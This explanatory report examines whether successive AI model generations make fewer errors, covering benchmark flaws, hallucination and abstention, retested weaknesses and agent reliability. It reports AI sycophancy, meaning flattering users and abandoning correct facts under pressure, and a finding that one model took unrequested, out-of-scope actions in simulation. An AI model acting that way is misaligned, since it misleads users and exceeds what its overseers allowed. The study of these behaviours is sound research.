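# Do More Capable AI Systems Make Fewer Errors? Model Generations, Retraining and Harm at Scale

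## What an error rate is and what changes it

Companies release more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems every few months. The newer versions usually score higher on standard tests, but they do not necessarily make fewer mistakes in daily use, which test scores do not directly measure. A system that errs less often can still do more harm in total if many more people use it.

An airline might hand its customer service to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to look up bookings, change them and move money. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an evaluation of such agents, lists some errors they made with simulated airline customers. An agent running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delayed flight when its instructions set the refund at $100. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget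 was $1,000. If the airline switched to next year's model, the agent might make fewer of these mistakes, but it might also make new ones. If a million customers use the agent, even a rare mistake will affect many of them.

A case is one use of a system that can go right or wrong, such as a question, a diagnosis, a booking or a mile driven. The error rate is the share of a stated set of cases that the system gets wrong. Capability is how hard a task the system can do at all. Researchers usually measure it by the average score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. Reliability is how dependably the system performs. It covers whether the system succeeds every time on the same task, withstands small changes in wording, and can predict when it may fail.

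In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take this idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, and treat it as separate from capability. They point out that an agent that always fails on the same tasks can get the same average score as one that fails at random. If the airline's agent fails one task in ten, staff can take over those tasks if they are always the same kind, but would have to check everything if the failures are random.

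A system can also decline to answer (abstention), for example by saying "I don't know". A model might answer 100 questions and get 30 wrong. If its developer then trains it to decline 40 of them, including 25 that it would have got wrong, it will give 55 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Its error rate falls from 30% to 5% of all questions, or 8% of those it answers, even though it can't answer any new questions and gives 15 fewer right answers. A low error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the abstention rate.

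### The error rate as a weighted sum

No model has an error rate by itself. The rate belongs to a model together with a set of cases, and the simplest way to see this is to sort the cases into kinds and add up:

error rate = Σ (share of cases of that kind) × (error on that kind)

Here are invented figures for the airline, with an old and a new model, in a normal week and in a week of storms.

| Kind of case | Share, normal week | Share, storm week | Error, old model | Error, new model |
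|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 80% | 60% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Refunds | 15% | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| Group rebookings | 5% | 25% | 30% | 10% |

In a normal week the old model's error rate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 5% + 0.05 × 30%, or 3.05%. About half of its errors come from group rebookings, which make up 5% of cases.

Now the airline installs the new model. A model update is any replacement or change of the model behind a service. It can be a small adjustment to the existing model or a new model generation, meaning a newly trained model that its developer releases as the successor to an earlier one. An update of any size changes the error columns of the table. With the new model, the normal-week rate falls to 2.15%, even though errors on simple changes, by far the most common kind of case, have gone up by half, so a customer who only ever changes seats has reason to think the service got worse.

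The storm increases the share of hard cases, as the share columns show, so the old model's error rate rises from 3.05% to 8.85% even though the model has not changed. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it handles in use. A shift can also raise the error rate within one kind of case, as when the airline changes its refund rule and the model keeps applying the old one.

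Retraining means training a model again, in full or in part, on newer or corrected data. Developers often do it because a shift in the cases a system receives has made its old errors a bigger problem. Like any other update, retraining changes the error rates on particular kinds of case, and it does not affect how often each kind arises. It should lower the error rate on the kinds that the new data cover, but it may not do so for other kinds.

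The model and the mix of cases can change at the same time, and then the overall error rate is misleading. If the airline installs the new model just as the storm hits, its records would show the error rate rising from 3.05% to 3.85%, even though the new model is clearly better on the same cases. Something similar may happen without a storm, since people tend to give harder work to a system once they find it more capable. Two models therefore have to be compared on the same cases, although the error rate customers experience also depends on which cases come in.

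### Accuracy, errors and nines

Developers mostly report accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right. If the system answers every case, the error rate is 100% minus accuracy. Readers tend to judge improvement by the percentage points gained, which are a poor guide to the share of errors removed. A nine-point gain from 50% to 59% cuts errors from 50 per hundred cases to 41, a reduction of less than a fifth, while the same gain from 90% to 99% cuts them from 10 to 1, a reduction of nine-tenths.

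Real scores show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models write code for existing software projects, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This large gain in capability cut errors from 76.7 to 19.7 per hundred, a little under fourfold, so 57 points reduced errors by a smaller factor than nine points do at the top of the scale. Near the top, small differences in score can mean larger relative differences in errors. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, which tracks a test of graduate-level science questions, gives the three best models as of September 2026 scores of 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The three may be tied, but at face value the third model makes 16% more errors than the first.

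Engineers avoid this problem by counting in nines. A success rate of 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts errors tenfold. The number of nines is minus the base-10 logarithm of the error rate, so a 95% success rate is about 1.3 nines. A rise from 90% to 99% adds one nine, while an equal rise from 50% to 59% adds less than a tenth of one.

| Success rate | Nines | Errors per million cases | Error-free trials needed as evidence |
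|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 100,000 | about 30 |
| 99% | 2 | 10,000 | about 300 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 100 | about 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 10 | about 300,000 |

AI research has paid little attention to the lower rows. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a regular life cycle for benchmarks. Researchers publish a benchmark on which models score below 50%, scores climb and level off at around 90 to 95%, and researchers then declare the benchmark saturated and move to a harder one. A benchmark therefore tends to go out of use when models have a little over one nine on it. The paper distinguishes a model's capabilities frontier, the most advanced tasks it can perform, from its reliability frontier, the most advanced tasks it can perform consistently without error. Standard practice is to track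 only the capabilities frontier.

### How many trials a low error rate needs

The last column of the table comes from the following calculation. Suppose a system has handled n cases without an error. Its true error rate, p, may still be above zero, because the system may have been lucky. If the cases are independent, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000 cases, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials with no errors.

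Few benchmarks come anywhere near that size. A perfect score on 500 tasks is still consistent with an error rate of 0.6%, or 6,000 errors per million cases. The 30,000 trials must also all be free of errors. A single error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second error.

The trials must also resemble the cases in use. If 30,000 trials followed the mix of cases in the airline's normal week, only 1,500 would be group rebookings. Even if all of those went well, the upper bound on the error rate for group rebookings would be 0.2%, twenty times the rate claimed overall. Strictly, error-free trials are evidence only about the model that produced them, so a developer who replaces that model has to argue that the old evidence still applies or run new trials.

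Testing alone is impractical for confirming very low error rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, evidence for that rate would require three billion flight hours without such an error, which would take a single aircraft more than 340,000 years of flying. Besides testing, aviation and nuclear engineers work out in advance the specific ways a system can fail.

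### Errors in the tests themselves

This section has so far assumed that answers are marked correctly. In practice, benchmarks contain mistakes, and these matter most when models are good. Suppose a share f of the tasks has a wrong answer key or a test that rejects correct work, and a model fails all of these along with a share e of the sound tasks. Its measured error is f + (1 − f) × e, which cannot fall below f. If f is 5%, a new model generation that halves e from 2% to 1% lowers measured error only from 6.9% to 6.0%.

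The airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, are an example. Rabanser and colleagues report that an earlier audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. An agent may still pass some of the faulty tasks, so the lowest error rate it can score may be below 48%. When Rabanser's team kept only the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose markedly for all the agents. The agents also looked better at judging their own work, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. But having fewer tasks makes the estimate less precise, and even a perfect score on 26 tasks is compatible with an error rate of about 11%.

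Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, very probably misreads its source on how common invalid benchmark questions are. It puts the rate at between 2% and 42% on nine widely used benchmarks, with the 42% for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The source, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), used statistics to pick out the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark, mainly those on which a model's success fits badly with its success on the rest of the test. People with relevant expertise then checked those questions, and at most 42 of the 50 (84%) proved invalid. The paper did not estimate the share of invalid questions in whole benchmarks. The Stanford chart also shows values of 9%, 23% and 31%, which cannot be percentages of 50 questions because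 a count out of 50 always gives an even percentage, but the chart's numbers make sense as counts of invalid questions among the 50.

Truong and colleagues count 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, or about 9%, using labels from the Vendrow team's revision. That share depends on what counts as invalid. When Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 questions together with the automatic grading, about 30 were faulty, nearly all because of the grader, which once accepted $7 and rejected $7.00. Such faults affect some models more than others. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before revision and second from the top after it.

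Programming tests have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a model passes one if its code passes a set of hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, an audit in which experienced engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material flaws in 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those examined and 16% of the benchmark. One hidden test called a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

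If no model could pass those 82 problems, the best possible score would be about 84%. The best actual score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the leading models would have removed about two thirds of their genuine failures with a gain of only six points. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible, and that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their official fixes from memory. Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the whole six-month gain. The comparison is rough, since different models may have set the two scores, but it means that the gain could reflect a large drop in real errors or hardly any.

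OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, audited that too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that incomplete fixes could pass, which pushes measured error below the true rate. Problems written specifically for a benchmark can have faults too, not just material scraped from the web. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the research-level problems in FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page reports that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of them.

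Bad questions explain many of the failures left on old, easy benchmarks, but not all of them. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up samples from fifteen of these benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models, inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed, and corrected or removed the bad ones. For most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent model failures were due to faults in the questions. The rest were real errors, and on most of the cleaned sets none of the models tested, the leading ones of January 2025, scored 100%. Most of the models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink", which asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

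## Wrong answers and other known weaknesses in successive models

A newer model usually answers more questions correctly than the one it replaces, but it can also give more wrong answers if it guesses where the older model would have declined to answer.

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions. It guesses on a share g of the others and declines the rest, and each guess has a chance q of being right. Then:

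right = k + (1 − k) × g × q

wrong = (1 − k) × g × (1 − q)

If an old model can reliably answer 40% of questions, guesses on 30% of the rest and gets one guess in ten right, it answers about 42% of all questions correctly and 16% wrongly. If its successor can reliably answer 55% but guesses on 80% of the rest, with the same success rate on guesses, correct answers rise to about 59% and wrong answers double to about 32%.

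In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about people, o3 gave more right answers and more wrong answers than the earlier reasoning model o1. According to the system card, the technical report released with the new models, o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and 16% wrongly, while o3 answered 59% correctly and 33% wrongly. If the remaining responses were abstentions, o3 attempted 29 more questions per hundred than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. The smaller o4-mini did worse than o1 on both counts, with 36% right and 48% wrong.

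The trend reversed in the next generation. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 generation, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row of this table can be derived from the others.

| SimpleQA | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
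| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 24% | 46% |

The newer model got slightly fewer questions right than o4-mini, but it cut wrong answers by about two thirds. It abstained on 51 more questions per hundred, which meant two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. If the two models know roughly the same things, only about 4% of o4-mini's extra guesses were right. A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would still rank o4-mini first.

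### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

OpenAI uses "hallucination" to mean a confident answer that isn't true, and argues that models keep hallucinating partly because the usual tests reward guessing. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday but names a date anyway will be right about once in 365 attempts, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of questions, the model that guesses scores higher. Since most leaderboards rank models by accuracy, developers have a reason to build models that guess.

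False answers start in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but even a larger model can't work out a pet's birthday from other facts, because the date follows no pattern. OpenAI says that later stages of training should ideally remove such errors, but that tests that reward guessing hinder this.

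Adam Kalai and his co-authors, whose research paper the OpenAI post summarises, propose a different marking scheme. The test tells the model how confident it should be before it answers, and takes off points for wrong answers to match. If the confidence threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right can then expect this score from answering:

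p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expression is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. Under accuracy-only scoring, t is zero, so any guess is worth making.

Applied to the SimpleQA results, the scheme gives these scores per hundred questions:

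| Threshold | Points lost per wrong answer | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 50% | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 75% | 3 | −201 | −56 |

Even a very small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking. The two models tie when a wrong answer loses about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4%. At a threshold of 50%, the newer model would have scored higher by declining every question, since fewer than half of its answers were right. This comparison is a little unfair to both models because SimpleQA states no threshold, and they might have declined more questions if their instructions had included one.

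The scheme deters wrong answers only if the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong. A model that is 95% confident in a false answer will still give it at any lower threshold. OpenAI replies that judging confidence takes much less computation than being accurate, and can be easier for a small model. For example, a model with no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

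But this reply also suggests why more capable models might have trouble. As a model learns a little about more subjects, it may get more questions on which it has only partial information. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and two German institutes tested this with 350 short questions. Models tended to abstain when asked about things the researchers had made up, but gave false answers far more often when asked about rarely cited papers or artworks in local galleries. The researchers attribute this to fragments about such obscure subjects in the training data, which are enough to trigger an answer but not to make it correct.

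Someone also has to choose the threshold, and that choice can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose one model gets 60 questions right and 30 wrong out of a hundred, and another gets 45 right and 5 wrong. The first scores higher if the threshold is below 37.5%, and the second scores higher if it is above. A low threshold might suit a pub quiz and a high one a question about drug doses, so a single leaderboard can't rank models for both uses. The scheme also works better for short answers than for long ones, which may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false.

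It is less clear that leaderboards are to blame for guessing. OpenAI argues that they give developers an incentive to build models that guess, but its own example somewhat weakens the argument. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined half the questions even though most leaderboards still ranked models by accuracy when it came out, so a developer can evidently reduce guessing before the tests change. Customers may matter as much as leaderboards, since a service that declines half of all factual questions could lose users to one that always answers, whatever the marking scheme. OpenAI also says that adding a few good hallucination tests has little effect while hundreds of others penalise abstention. This seems plausible, but nobody has yet shown how much models would improve if the main tests changed.

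### Newer models on harder questions

Short factual questions no longer distinguish the leading models, at least when they can search the web. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 Thinking with web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of such questions. About 3% of the benchmark's questions are probably faulty, so scores have little room to rise.

The researchers who ran the experiment on half-known subjects therefore built a harder test, HalluHard, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The researchers check whether each source the tested model cites exists and whether it supports what the model says.

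| Model | Hallucination rate without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 79.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet | 65.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers wanted hard questions, and ordinary users would see fewer errors. The most relevant comparison for successive models is between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, where the rate fell by 18 points, or a quarter. But GPT-5.2 Thinking also reasons for longer, so some of the fall may come from that rather than from the newer model. The three Claude models differ mainly in size.

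Reasoning doesn't always help. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model. Models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

Access to web search halved the rate for Claude Opus 4.5, a larger difference than the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking made. On the research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors, such as citing papers that don't exist, from 38.6% to 7%. Its rate of claims that the cited source didn't support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a similar rate of reference errors, 6.4%, but 51.6% of its content was unsupported. A user who checks only that the cited paper exists will therefore miss most of these errors.

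Errors also carried over within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, and hallucination rates rose with each turn in every field except programming. In programming the rate fell, and the follow-up questions tended to be narrower, such as a request to fix one function.

Another test, AA-Omniscience, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test's hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Calculated the same way from the SimpleQA figures, o4-mini's rate would be 75 out of 76, or 99%, and GPT-5-thinking-mini's would be 26 out of 78, or 33%.

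A model can improve and still look worse by this measure. Suppose it gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. If its successor gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and declines 10, the rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%, even though it gives 30 more right answers and no more wrong ones. The measure can also make a model look better than it is, since one that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

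In November 2026, Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4.2%, among models that get at least 45% of the questions right, according to Artificial Analysis data reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). Voss describes this as hallucinating on 4.2% of factual questions, which overstates it, because the rate is a share of only the questions the model didn't get right. Those were at most 55% of the total, so the model hallucinated on at most about 2.3% of all questions.

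Voss also cites this year's Stanford AI Index, in which Grok 4.2 had the best rate of 25 models on the same benchmark, at about 22%. That would be a fall of about four fifths within a year, but the two figures may come from different versions of the test. We also can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from models knowing more rather than declining to answer more often.

### Fifty published weaknesses, retested

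Researchers have documented many other weaknesses in language models, from miscounting the letters in a word to favouring their own writing. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings of this kind. For each finding, they ran the same setup on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to see how the effect changed with release date.

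They then compared the fitted effect at the end of September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. An effect of 1 means the weakness is as strong as it was in the original paper, and 0 means it is gone. Queen and Zou call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, losing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations, giving up correct answers when a user objects |
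| Weakened | 17 | Inventing names of software packages, false answers in niche fields, social biases, falling for prompts that get round safety rules |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | Favouring its own text as a judge, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

Of the 50 weaknesses, 39 have diminished or disappeared, which is good evidence that later models don't just repeat the known errors of earlier ones. The weaknesses that have disappeared are mostly failures of capability. Weaknesses in preference and judgement have been more persistent, perhaps because a developer can check a letter count against a correct answer but has no such answer for how much praise an essay deserves.

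The weaknesses faded after about 16 months on average, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in Nature. At the extremes it reports, models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematics about a month and a half after researchers first described the problem, while a tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

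Queen and Zou's average time to expiry doesn't show how long a typical weakness lasts, because it covers only the findings that have expired and leaves out the 28 that haven't. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a report in the Russian magazine TechInsider, Gubailovsky writes that about 60% of the weaknesses were still noticeable two years after publication.

A finding can also count as "expired" while models still make a fair number of errors. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the citations in short literature reviews by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, were fake. If the effect is simply that percentage, the finding would count as expired once the rate fell to 11%. The best models have done much better. Queen and Zou found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up citations, and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*,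 a commentary on the retest, describes the leading models' rate as at or close to zero. But some of the models still invent citations, and a finding can expire based on the trend line even if the effect remains strong in a few of them.

A more serious worry is that the retest reused the original setups. Many people have asked chatbots how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", and developers may well have trained their models on that question or similar ones. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a separate effort to track model behavior over time, warns that fixed public prompts can enter training data, and that long-running comparisons therefore need fresh prompts alongside the old ones. If that happened here, some of the 22 weaknesses may have faded more on the published prompts than in general.

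The choice of findings also limits what we can conclude about total error. The papers date from late 2022 to late 2025 and are widely cited, so they probably lean towards striking effects, which often shrink when measured again. They also describe weaknesses researchers had already noticed, usually in older models, so a retest can show those weaknesses fading but can't count new ones. In September 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unrequested, out-of-scope actions in simulation more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. UA.News also notes that the analysis appeared as a blog post without peer review.

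HalluHard may complicate the finding about citations. The most common remaining error in that test was citing a real paper for something it doesn't say. This is harder to catch than a made-up paper, which anyone can check by searching for the title. HalluHard tested older models than the ones Queen and Zou praise, so the newest may do better here too. Still, Queen and Zou classify false answers in niche fields as weakened rather than expired.

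Improvements in the newest models take time to reach the work people do with AI. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes how Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited 2.47 million biomedical papers. Fabricated references rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 in the first weeks of 2026. Topaz thinks the probable cause is wider use of language models, including older ones.

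Research about AI lags in a similar way. Turner cites an April 2026 study reporting that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question. The study tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

### Whether newer models flatter users more

Of the strengthened findings, the one on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, got the most attention. Gubailovsky's article is titled, in translation, "AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more", and UA.News also reports that modern models more often approve of users' preferences.

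Queen and Zou retested eleven findings about sycophancy and deception, and six no longer held, including the finding that models abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. The finding that grew stronger was narrower: models praise something more if the user has said they like it.

Parikh (2026) also finds in *Conduct Under Pressure* that newer models give in less. He put 60 models from 13 companies through scripted conversations in which a user insists, begs, flatters or grieves. A model gives in if it abandons a correct fact, writes a document that it should refuse to write, or encourages a plan that will lose the user money. The rank correlation between how often a model gave in and its score on a public index of capability was between −0.64 and −0.69, which is a fairly strong relationship with many exceptions. A correlation of −1 would mean that every more capable model gave in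 less often than every less capable one.

Earlier reports had found that sycophancy grows with the size of a model. Both results could be true, since a developer can train a large new model to be less sycophantic than an old one of the same size. But neither the 60-model comparison nor the retest shows what caused the change, and *Low-Cost Assays* makes this point about its own results. Newer models differ from older ones in size, price tier and training method, so a trend across release dates describes only the models that companies happened to release.

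*SPINE* (2026) tested models under sustained pressure in long conversations. It counted a collapse as sycophancy only if the model had first stated the correct position, which separates giving in from not knowing. Collapses were measured every five turns, and the rate rose with the number of turns for all the models, so a model that holds firm through one or two objections may still give way later. Models resisted better when the user wanted help with something unethical than when the user kept asserting something false.

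Users like praise and approval, which may make these harder to train away than factual errors. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a study in Science, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, that found eleven leading models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Participants in the experiments preferred the sycophantic models. A developer who trains on users' ratings can therefore make the problem worse, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025. The study measured one set of models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, so it shows how common this approval is but not whether it is growing.

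Training or instructing a model to resist users can go too far as well. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built 500 scenarios in which a simulated user with some personal trouble presses a model over five messages. They scored separately whether the model kept to the evidence and whether it acknowledged the user's feelings. For instance, if a user has just been humiliated for saying that the earth is flat, the model should say that it is round and still show some sympathy. The eight models tended to give in under sustained pressure, but when instructed to put accuracy first, they often became cold and dismissive instead. A test that measured only whether a model gives in would count that change as an improvement.

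## Whether a model succeeds every time on the same task

Most of the results so far show how often a model is right on average, but not whether a model that gets a task right once would get it right again.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs. The steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. The erratic agent can solve every task, but only four times in five. Two measures tell them apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then for that task:

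pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The score on a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

Pass@k suits work that someone can easily check before using it. A programmer, for example, can ask for five versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that passes. When every attempt reaches a customer, as in the airline's case, pass^k is more suitable. According to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench* page, pass^k originated with τ-bench, the customer service benchmark.

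If an agent's average success rate is a, its pass^k must be between aᵏ and a. For pass^5, that range is 33% to 80% when the average is 80%, but only 95% to 99% when the average is 99%. A very high average therefore leaves much less uncertainty about how consistently the agent succeeds on the same task.

Real agents succeed consistently on far fewer tasks than their average success rates suggest. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites a τ-bench finding that agents with a 60% success rate on single attempts may succeed consistently on only 25% of tasks. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports a test of 18 models on routine office tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass^5, the share of tasks solved in all five runs, at 52%. Its score rose only to about 60% under the most generous scoring. If that scoring counts a task as solved when any of the five runs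 succeeds, GPT-5.5 failed about 40% of the tasks every time and had mixed results on only about 8%. Toloka sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that agents need more work.

### Four kinds of reliability

The most detailed study of this question is by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that an assistant answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files, and the 26 sound airline tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. They planned to run each task five times.

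| Dimension | What the researchers did | What the score compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated each task unchanged | Outcomes, steps taken and costs across runs |
| Robustness | Rephrased instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail | Accuracy after the change with normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | Stated confidence with actual results |
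| Safety | Had GPT-4o read the record of each run for broken rules | How often the agent broke rules, and how seriously |

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous in the other 1%.

The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. Runs still differ at that setting, partly because the server's load can change how numbers are rounded. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran on their default settings.

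The outcome part of the consistency score compares successes and failures on the same task. A pass-or-fail result with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives the score:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

With five runs per task, only three scores are possible.

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
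|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. The formula treats success and failure alike, so an agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, as does one that fails nine times in ten. An agent that can't do any of the tasks would get a perfect consistency score of 1.

On the airline tasks, two of the tested models had similar outcome consistency but very different accuracy. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives that model an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives Anthropic's small model from March 2024 an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.761.

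These figures fit three runs per task, not the five in the paper. If there were three, GPT-5.2 must have had mixed results on 6 of the 26 tasks, solved 12 or 13 every time, and failed 7 or 8 every time. Its pass^3 was therefore 46% or 50%, compared with its average of 60%. Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on 7 tasks and solved at most 3 every time. It was consistent mainly because it failed the same 16 to 18 tasks on every run.

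### What improved in two years

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online companion to the paper, averages each agent's scores over the two benchmarks. The table compares Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, with GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The last column gives the highest score among the 15 agents on each measure.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 | Highest of the 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
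| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Share of runs with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. The raw scores exaggerate this contrast, because a model that failed five tasks in six already had a reliability score of 0.69 and so had little room to improve. It is fairer to compare how far each measure remains from a perfect score. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, failures fell by a factor of 2.9, while the gap between the reliability score and 1 fell by a factor of 1.9, so reliability still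 improved less than capability.

Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong than open-ended work on the web.

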